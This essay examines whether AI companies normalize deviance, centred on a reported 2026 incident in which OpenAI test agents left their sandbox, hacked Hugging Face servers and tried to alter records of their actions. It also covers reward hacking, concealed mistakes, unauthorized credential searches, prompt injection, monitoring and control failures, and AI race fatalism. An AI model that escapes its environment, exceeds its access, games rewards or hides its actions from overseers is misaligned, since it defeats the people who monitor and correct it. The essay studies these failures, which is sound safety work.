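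Other surveys also found shortages. In ISACA's survey, 39% said their security teams were somewhat underfunded and another 16% said significantly underfunded. Information Age reports that the largest gap in graduates' skills was in responding to incidents. These shortages may help explain why so many organizations expect AI-related incidents but don't rehearse for them. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% had not run exercises for AI incidents. In Britain, 76% of large businesses had a formal plan for responding to incidents but only 21% of micro businesses did, as we would expect if preparation depended on having staff to do it.

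A lack of authority may be the hardest of these shortages to see from outside, because it does not appear in a budget. In ManageEngine's survey, 59% of leaders said business priorities always or often took precedence over security. A security chief may have the money and engineers to repair a payment system but lack the authority to take it offline for an hour during the holiday shopping season.

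Records of a security team's requests can help show whether a delay came from fatalism or from a lack of authority, staff or money. Suppose a critical server has gone 60 days without a repair. If the team requested an hour of downtime and a sales director refused, it lacked authority. If the request was approved but nobody had time to do the work, it lacked staff. If the finance department would not buy a replacement the team needed, it lacked money. Fatalism becomes a plausible explanation when the team had all three and never tried to fix the server.

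Even then, the team may have stopped asking because managers kept refusing, just as the analyst gave up reporting the unprotected database. A new manager could test this by offering two hours of monthly downtime that sales staff cannot cancel and seeing whether the repairs start again.

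## How AI companies have handled warnings and near misses

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies selling AI agents, which can send emails or run code without a person approving each step, were making the same mistake NASA had made with its seals. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger says that models don't always follow their instructions, especially when an attacker has planted other instructions in something they read (prompt injection). Vendors let the model's output trigger important actions anyway. Because this usually goes well, he wrote, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" and sometimes drop human checks because "it worked last time".

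An agent's good record may be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's was, because every shuttle launch put the seals under pressure, while an agent may rarely encounter an attack. Suppose an email assistant would obey any malicious instruction it read, but only one email in 100,000 contained one. It would have a 90% chance of handling 10,000 emails without an incident. Its owner would have learned that attacks were rare, but not whether the assistant could resist one.

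Rehberger's argument is about a whole industry, but some vendors may have knowingly decided that the convenience was worth the risk, rather than letting their standards slip. Telling the two apart requires knowing what particular people saw and why they carried on. The case with the most public evidence involves OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whose agents broke into another company in July 2026 without any outside attacker directing them.

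### The alert of June 27

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the agents left their test environment and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the incident on August 26. The dates below come from two accounts of that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

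| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the agents. They decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 8–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected |
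| July 19–20 | Another alert went off, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

OpenAI had eleven days between the first alert and the start of the main attack. About 700 agents eventually took part. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and got into some of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", though it added that this was clear only in hindsight.

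The on-call staff knew none of this on June 27, and a company that stopped a test at every alert might never finish one. But the tool had flagged something real, the staff had traced it to the agents, and another team had seen agents breaking the rules a month earlier. Either OpenAI had failed to pass that warning on to the on-call staff, or they had heard it and may have found the new alert less worrying because nothing bad had happened the first time.

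### Did OpenAI's standards slip?

OpenAI's case fairly clearly meets two of the conditions for normalization of deviance, a stated standard and repeated departures from it. OpenAI did not allow these agents to use the internet, but they did so more than once. It is much less certain that OpenAI's staff accepted these departures in good faith because no harm had followed.

The decision to let one test continue is little evidence compared with NASA's years of written waivers. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the May warning and the attack, and neither account describes anyone relaxing the rule about internet access.

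A better candidate for normalization is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by a method its developers did not intend. OpenAI described fighting it as "a constant effort" and said it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had observed. According to Axios, the company found that models had sometimes earned rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. The problem extends beyond OpenAI, and the UK's AI Security Institute found in a recent study that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

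Staff who have seen hundreds of models cheat harmlessly could easily regard one more case as routine, as NASA's engineers did with eroded seals before the Challenger disaster. The OpenAI incident would closely resemble Challenger if the company's records showed on-call staff citing earlier harmless cases as a reason to let the test run, but not if they had misread the alert.

OpenAI may also have underestimated its models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts thought the breach showed the models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Yet the tested models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The company also gave them a lot of time on problems that the test's designers suspected might be impossible, and it later found that this combination produced the worst behavior. Underestimating a model is a serious mistake, but it is different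 from carrying on while knowing that a model is over the limit.

### Missing precautions, haste and the lack of a stopping rule

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI partly agrees. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, blamed "a combination" of weak internal controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

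In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also think OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. These methods are part of AI control, which means limiting and monitoring agents' actions whether or not the agents are well behaved. But they think decades-old security practices are not enough, because agents will get harder to control as they become more capable. They want more research on control, usable tools based on that research, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

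Their account is more believable because it required them to admit a mistake. They write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model.

Missing precautions probably explain most of the breach. OpenAI's monitoring did not warn the researchers running the test, and a company cannot have grown lax about using a control it never installed. But missing precautions do not explain what happened on June 27, when the monitoring tool worked and people decided that the test could continue.

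A clear rule for when to stop might have changed that decision. Suppose that pausing a test costs $100,000 and letting a real escape continue costs $20 million. OpenAI should then pause whenever the chance of a real escape is above 0.5%. June 27 was a Saturday, and an engineer on call over a weekend is unlikely to do that calculation. Even if the engineer thought an alert was probably nothing and was right 95% of the time, letting the test run would be a mistake, because the remaining 5% chance is well above 0.5%. If the rule were to stop the test after any unauthorized use of the internet, nobody would have to make that judgment.

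OpenAI says it can now detect and stop unsafe tests faster, but a later incident suggests that slow human response remained a weakness. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article about a former employee's criticisms, a monitoring system raised an alarm during another training run after OpenAI had tightened security, but did not shut the model down. Someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. That is much faster than the week OpenAI took to discover the Hugging Face breach, but still enough time for agents to do a lot.

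Haste is harder to separate from normalization, because Vaughan counted pressure to produce among the causes of the Challenger disaster. Complaints about haste at OpenAI predate these incidents. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). The two explanations do imply different reactions on June 27. A rushed employee might have worried about the alert but been reluctant to delay the work, whereas one who had come to see such behavior as normal would not have worried. Interviews with the people on duty could show which it was.

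Staff turnover may make either problem worse. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists several safety leaders who left the company, beginning with Leike. People who leave take with them their memory of earlier warnings and of why the company set its limits where it did. Their replacements may assume that whatever the company tolerates when they arrive is the standard.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

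David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous model abilities, and had overseen safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarizes his complaint about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge.

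Robinson accepted that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. But he objected that this way of working guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems become more powerful. This is a version of "when, not if", but Robinson did not conclude that effort was useless. He wanted a different method because he thought failures were inevitable under this one.

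An AI company can seem much safer because its models rarely fail, even as its expected losses grow. Suppose a company's first model has a 20% chance of causing a failure that costs $10 million. With each new generation, the company's fixes halve the chance of a failure, but the model's greater abilities quadruple the cost. Five generations later, the chance has fallen to about 0.6% and the cost has risen to about $10 billion, so the expected loss has grown from $2 million to $64 million.

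With fixes this effective, trial and error reduces the expected loss only if the damage less than doubles each time. OpenAI could therefore be right about its fixes and still be increasing the danger. Nobody has reliable figures for how well the fixes work or how fast the damage grows, so this calculation doesn't show that Robinson is right.

Robinson proposed instead that AI companies run more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The aim is to prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson wrote that AI companies did not know how to work this way, "but other people do". At OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping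 planes flying safely or reactors from melting down.

June 27 is a good example of what redundancy could do. If each of two reviewers wrongly dismisses one serious alert in five, requiring both to agree before an alert is dismissed reduces that to one in 25, provided their mistakes are independent. But two engineers who have seen dozens of harmless alerts may well make the same mistake, much as the shuttle's backup seal could fail in the same conditions as the first. The second reviewer should therefore come from outside the team and have no deadline that depends on the test.

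The comparison with nuclear engineering works less well for the models themselves. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* says that before engineers trust a critical machine, they have to know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters, and understand it well enough to predict from its parts that it will work. Nobody can do this for a large AI model. Robinson seems to have seen the difficulty, because he also wanted companies to develop a new science for making models behave safely when unobserved, before they built much stronger ones. Until that science exists, nuclear engineering is more useful as a guide to the things around the model, such as its internet access and the people who can shut it down.

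OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson told Reuters. The company also said it was tightening security in its testing systems, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

### The defense of learning from failures

Defenders of iterative deployment can argue that companies can find some problems only by releasing their models. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a comment that no small team of testers, however skilled, can draw out everything a model can do the way the internet will after its release. A company that kept its models private for years might then release a very powerful one with many undiscovered problems. Releasing weaker models first lets the company find such problems while mistakes do less harm.

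After Leike resigned in 2024, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model" and that it was fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

Kapoor and Narayanan offer evidence for the view that failures happen early enough for people to learn from them. They point out that the recent incidents became public while rogue agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. On this view, the Hugging Face breach was a useful near miss because it did relatively little damage and drew a fierce public reaction. Willison had worried that nobody would care about insecure agents until something made headlines. The breach did make headlines, although it was not a case of prompt injection.

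But this defense is mostly about releasing products, and the breach happened during an internal test. OpenAI has since released one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model it had never released carried out most of the breach. Caution about releases would not have prevented it. The test was also not a safe place to fail, which a company needs if it wants to learn from small failures.

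Trial and error also requires people to see their errors. Platformer reports that agents repeatedly tried to alter the records of what they had done, mostly without success. METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the breach, used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyze the agents' transcripts. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of this. If later models are better at hiding what they do, companies could detect fewer failures and learn less from each one they detect.

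### A rising count of incidents

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. According to Fried and Sabin, models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they were not authorized to use, and uploaded files to the public internet. Two days earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan had written that details of many other cases involving OpenAI's agents had become public in the previous two weeks.

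Some of the newly disclosed uploads happened in October and January, long before the Hugging Face breach in July. The longer list is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's agents were getting worse or that its fixes had failed, though it does show that the July breach was not an isolated incident. To show a trend, OpenAI would have to report the number of incidents per thousand test runs and how thoroughly it searched for them in each period.

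In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A company that has disclosed no such incidents may have safe models, or it may not have checked. If the press and regulators punish whichever company discloses the most incidents, other companies will have a reason to check less carefully.

The words a company uses for such cases could also affect whether its standards slip. Suppose an agent switched off safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, and staff called this "benign over-persistence", meaning that the agent was only trying too hard to finish its task. They might be right about the motive, but the company would lose just as much monitoring as if the agent had been trying to escape.

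As with near misses, people would probably be more likely to act on a blunter description, such as "an agent disabled our monitoring and lied about it". The label "over-persistence" would do no harm if staff kept looking for the cause, but the company's standards would be slipping if they began to file similar cases under it without investigating them.

### Evidence that OpenAI is learning

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed the release of its Astra model. Constantin reports that around the start of October it canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

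The canceled launch is probably the best evidence against a NASA-style drift, because OpenAI set a test and gave up the launch when the model failed it, before anyone outside the company had been hurt. A pause after an embarrassing public failure would be weaker evidence, since almost any organization will do that. NASA also grounded the shuttle for obviously dangerous problems, but Lawrence Mulloy waived the constraint on shuttle launches six times in a row.

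By November OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The system worked as intended if that model passed the tests its predecessor had failed. But if OpenAI made the tests easier without a good technical reason, it loosened its standards in the way Vaughan described.

OpenAI also made its investigation of the breach public. Three days after accepting responsibility, it promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out about a month later. No law required this much detail, as Platformer notes. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions, and the two groups published their own 91-page analysis.

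OpenAI asked the outside researchers to investigate only July 7 to July 13. That period began ten days after the June 27 alert, so it excluded the decision to let the test continue. It also ended before the following week, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. The researchers learned a great deal about how the agents behaved during the week of the attack, but much less about how people at OpenAI had judged the earlier warnings. By contrast, the Challenger commission questioned the managers themselves. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, which might reveal more of the company's internal records.

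In September OpenAI introduced a process for reporting incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI says it will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security concerns can delay the details. An employee who is overruled can appeal to senior leaders. NASA also had many formal reviews, but its worried engineers had no comparable commitment that outsiders would hear about a problem within days.

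A reporting process is useful only if staff are willing to use it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that the public needed to know what kind of information it was before judging whether the dismissals were justified. His remarks appear in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The dismissals have little to do with safety if the three leaked trade secrets, but if they were trying to warn someone, their colleagues may now be slower to report the next problem.

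Other companies had a chance to treat the breach as a near miss of their own. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that the right response was "to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us". The near-miss experiments support this attitude. But this is only one employee's statement, and whether Anthropic changes how it runs its own tests will be better evidence of the company's response.

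Outside auditors could check some of this. AI companies have promised to use them under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on September 29.

The auditors' power will matter as much as their expertise. An auditor whom a company pays and can replace, particularly under a voluntary agreement, may have as little authority as the safety office NASA set up after Challenger. What the auditors choose to examine will also matter. An auditor who visited OpenAI on July 7 and asked only about breaches would have heard nothing about Hugging Face, but one who asked to see every alert that staff had decided to ignore could have found the one from June 27, a day before the main attack began.

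## Whether belief in inevitability weakens caution among people who build AI

Some people who build AI expect harms they think they cannot prevent. They may believe that someone will build advanced AI even if they refuse to, that a determined government will steal their models however well they guard them, or that disaster is coming whatever anyone does. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. The first affects whether a company keeps building, the second affects how much it spends on guarding its models, and the third affects whether anyone does safety work at all.

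### "If we stop, others will not"

Several companies and at least two countries could build advanced AI. One argument for continuing is that if the most careful company stops, less careful people will build the same technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that staff there understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" for this reason, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

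The argument assumes that one company's decision to stop would not lower the total risk. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) replied that people leave valuable technologies alone more often than the argument suggests. The US drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to hold back.

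These examples show that restraint is possible, but a country that did without cloning gave its rivals no military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer but less encouraging comparison. In 1946 the United States offered to put them under international control. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Grace counts the later effort to limit the spread of these weapons as a success.

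Grace also questioned whether AI developers are in an arms race. In her simplest model, a side that builds loses one unit, and if it builds alone, it also takes ten units from the other side. If a disaster happens, each side loses ten. The table shows one side's average result.

| Who builds | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only this side | +9 | −1 | −11 |
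| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk of disaster, each side should build regardless of what the other does. If disaster is certain, neither should ever build. If the risk is 50%, each should do what the other does.

Many AI developers put the risk nearer 10%, and with these numbers they should still build regardless of what their rival does. But the model treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, a developer's results at a 10% risk become −11 if both build, −2 if only it builds, −19 if only its rival builds, and 0 if neither does. Each side should then build only if it expects the other to, so the belief that AI will be built anyway could be the reason it gets built.

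This calculation also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If joining the race makes everyone hurry and raises the risk from 10% to more than 18%, a company should stay out even while its rival builds. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Grace says her models are flawed, but the models do show that "others will build it" is not enough to justify building it too.

Grace suspects that people also dismiss delay too easily, treating a temporary pause as equivalent to none. A five-year delay would matter a great deal if researchers used the time well.

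The race argument can also change how much danger people accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organizations use a supposed arms race with China to justify looser standards. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He also thought engineers should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept.

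Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, or a hundred times Starr's limit. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably reject the comparison, because they consider such risks speculative and think that talk of them helps companies avoid ordinary safety standards. But anyone who accepts Hubinger's estimate needs a very strong reason to keep building AI, and people usually cite the race argument.

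### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI wrote a version of the argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

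There is some logic to this. Suppose a rival's unprotected model gives a criminal group a 60% chance of carrying out an attack, and an unprotected OpenAI model would independently give it a 30% chance. OpenAI's safeguards would lower the group's chance of success by 30 percentage points if the rival's model did not exist, but by only 12 with that model available. This is another case of rational fatalism, in which a rival's conduct, rather than a virus, makes the precaution less useful.

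Such a rule could lead several companies to weaken their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a model that blocks 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be stricter. Another company could then cite OpenAI's 91% as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Each step might add little risk, so the requirement to consider overall risk could prevent this only if the company adds up the steps instead of judging each one separately.

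Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there and was speaking for himself, told Nolan's readers that companies also keep building partly because of commercial pressure, which would exist even if everyone thought the race could be stopped.

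These two policies are probably the clearest evidence that belief in inevitability weakens caution, because both companies gave up part of a fixed limit and cited what others might do. A defender of the changes could reply that a weaker promise the company will keep is better than a stronger one it would break under pressure, which protects nobody. That is fair, but removing a limit also makes it harder for outsiders to see standards slip. In November Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Executives would then make that decision when the company had the most to lose by holding back.

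A rule that depends on what rivals do could also make companies more careful. For example, Anthropic could promise to stop training larger models if OpenAI and Google did the same and let inspectors check. In the version of Grace's game where each side should copy the other, such promises could move everyone from building to waiting. However, Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies would risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

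### "A determined state will steal it anyway"

A trained AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model, without paying for its training and without the developer's safeguards. Some people conclude that there is little point in guarding the weights closely, because a powerful government could eventually get them.

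*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the think tank RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a model's weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded that reaching that level would take much more investment over several years. But it also recommended measures that companies could begin at once, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people reach them. Those measures would also help against criminals and dishonest employees, who are much easier to stop.

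The timing of a theft matters even when the thief is a state. Suppose a company's best model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, spies have a 40% chance each year of stealing the company's best model at the time, and better security would cut that chance to 20%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would fall only from 99% to 89%, so a pessimist could still call theft almost inevitable. But the chance of losing a model during the six months when it is most valuable would fall from about 23% to 11%.

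Believing that theft is unstoppable also undermines the race argument that a company must build a dangerous system before China does. If China will steal whatever the company builds, building it first gives China the system sooner. Someone who holds both beliefs should want to secure the model before training it, or else not train it.

An Anthropic spokesperson said in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). A company resigned to theft would have little reason to accept such a delay. The spokesperson did not specify which attackers the extra security was meant to stop, so the statement is weak evidence that Anthropic could keep out a capable state.

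### How hard to try when the odds are bad

On April 1, 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the best-known statement of the bleakest of the three beliefs. He wrote that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was close to zero, and that people working on the problem should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". Although the essay appeared on April Fools' Day, most of it was serious.

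The phrase sounds like surrender, but Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He defined dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the measure is

log₂[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Each doubling of the odds of survival earns one point, so going from 0.1% to 0.2% earns as much as going from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky hoped this scoring would keep people working when doubling the chance of survival would only take it, in round numbers, "from 0% to 0%".

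The scale makes small gains visible, but it does not show how much effort they deserve. The step from 33% to 50% adds almost 170 times as much to the chance of survival as the step from 0.1% to 0.2%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when the odds seemed closer to even, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. The low chance of success had reduced his effort, and he thought that was reasonable.

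Suppose survival requires solving ten independent problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved. The chance of solving all ten is about 0.1%, and guaranteeing a solution to one of them raises it to about 0.2%. The arithmetic resembles that of the eleven unrepaired servers, but the fatalist has a better argument here because extinction, unlike a break-in, can happen only once.

Such a small gain is still not a good reason to stop, because with eight billion people alive, an extra tenth of a percentage point in the chance of survival is worth eight million lives on average. The value of solving one problem also depends on whether the others are solved. If the other nine were already solved, solving the last would raise the chance of survival by 50 points, about 500 times as much as solving the first. People who believe that everyone else has given up will therefore think their own work is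 worth much less than they would if they expected others to succeed.

Yudkowsky was at least as worried about false hope as about despair. A researcher might assume that some unlikely thing is true because otherwise everyone is doomed, then do the same with the next problem. After three such assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being right, the researcher is planning for a situation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. He also warned that desperate people might excuse unethical schemes that would not work anyway.

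Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the "dying with dignity" strategy for the sake of argument but thought the slogan would demotivate people. It made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who had stopped fighting. Ladish borrowed an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game. A good player in that position knows that defeat is likely and plans for those cards.

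A commenter objected that a card player knows which cards are left, while nobody knows all the ways that AI could go well. The commenter worried that people who wrongly think they have found the only way for AI to go well might do something reckless, and that even a few of them could cause great harm. Ladish agreed that the concern was legitimate, but thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

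Ladish had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. But one reader of Yudkowsky's essay wrote that it had finally convinced them to work on the problem. Two anecdotes cannot show which reaction is more common, though research on perceived efficacy suggests that people's response depends on whether they can see something useful to do. MIRI did not give up, but its pessimism changed what it worked on. In a 2024 strategy update, it said it expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

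### What AI workers did in 2026

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories acknowledged that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). They accepted the main premise of the race argument but used it as a reason to act together.

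Signatories had little to lose because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI had also helped with the wording. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, so some may have seen a risk in signing.

Coxon gave up much more to speak out. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. In his resignation post, he asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

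Coxon also gave the most direct description of fatalism inside these companies. He told Time magazine, in a passage Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He said people had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. If he is right, these employees were fatalistic about the race but not about their own jobs, and may have kept working just as hard on safety while no longer asking whether the company should build the next model.

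Two of Coxon's former colleagues supported parts of his account without resigning. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone. He also wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. A risk estimate somewhat above 10% leaves plenty of room for success, so his decision to keep working on alignment is consistent with thinking that the work matters.

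Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published his reasons on September 11. He was joining METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Benton described safety researchers who feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. He thought that slowing AI was technically possible but that the public would not demand it while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening. He does not seem to have given up, since he left to work on independent checks.

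The companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown as well. In September Hubinger quoted an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about pacing AI development, and wrote that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Amodei repeated the concern when Anthropic went public, according to Mills. Sam Altman had said in July that it was in everyone's interest to slow down as models became more capable. A month later, OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

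Leaders who think they can stop only if the others do too would behave like this, but so would leaders who want credit for caution without giving anything up. Bengio takes the harsher view and writes that their actions are not those of people "who truly believe they have a choice". The leaders would be easier to believe if they published the exact conditions under which they would stop. OpenAI's later decisions to cancel one launch and stop some training count in its favor, though they followed serious incidents and failed tests.

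In October Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He believes safety work there is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to hire the people who leave.

The case for staying is that employees can see and change things that outsiders cannot. Bengio concedes that employees have far more information and resources than the public does. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a charitable funder to Anthropic to help design the character of its models, which an outside critic could not easily do.

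Being easy to replace weakens both the case for leaving a company and the case for staying, though people on both sides sometimes cite it. If someone equally good would fill the job, leaving does little to slow the company and staying does little to make it safer. Employees whom the company would struggle to replace have the most reason to think hard about the choice.

By late November, the argument had moved to unreleased models. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that this alone would not make them safe, and the Hugging Face breach supports that, since it came mostly from an unreleased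 model.

The employees who doubted that a model could be released safely were asking for more caution, so their doubt was not fatalism. One researcher's comment was closer to fatalism: if companies make models smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them, and many existing safety methods will stop working. Someone who believes this might give up on those methods or campaign to stop training, and the report describes people who wanted training to stop.

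### Who speaks and who stays silent

This evidence gives a distorted picture of AI workers because most of it comes from people who chose to speak. Employees who talk to reporters about their company's safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. Signatures on an open letter also provide no information about the people who ignored it.

Resignations can make a company's staff look more confident in a survey even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are very worried about disaster. If 100 of them leave and only ten of their replacements are equally worried, the very worried share falls from 30% to 21%. If the people who left were also the most likely to question a risky test, the company would have become less careful too.

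Hiring may also select for people who believe AI is inevitable. Those who think AI could be stopped may never apply to a company that builds it, while those who think it is coming anyway have less reason to object. If the belief is widespread among employees, that might therefore reflect only who took the job. The belief may also be convenient for people who already want to stay. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, though his comforting belief was that the danger was remote and others would fix it.

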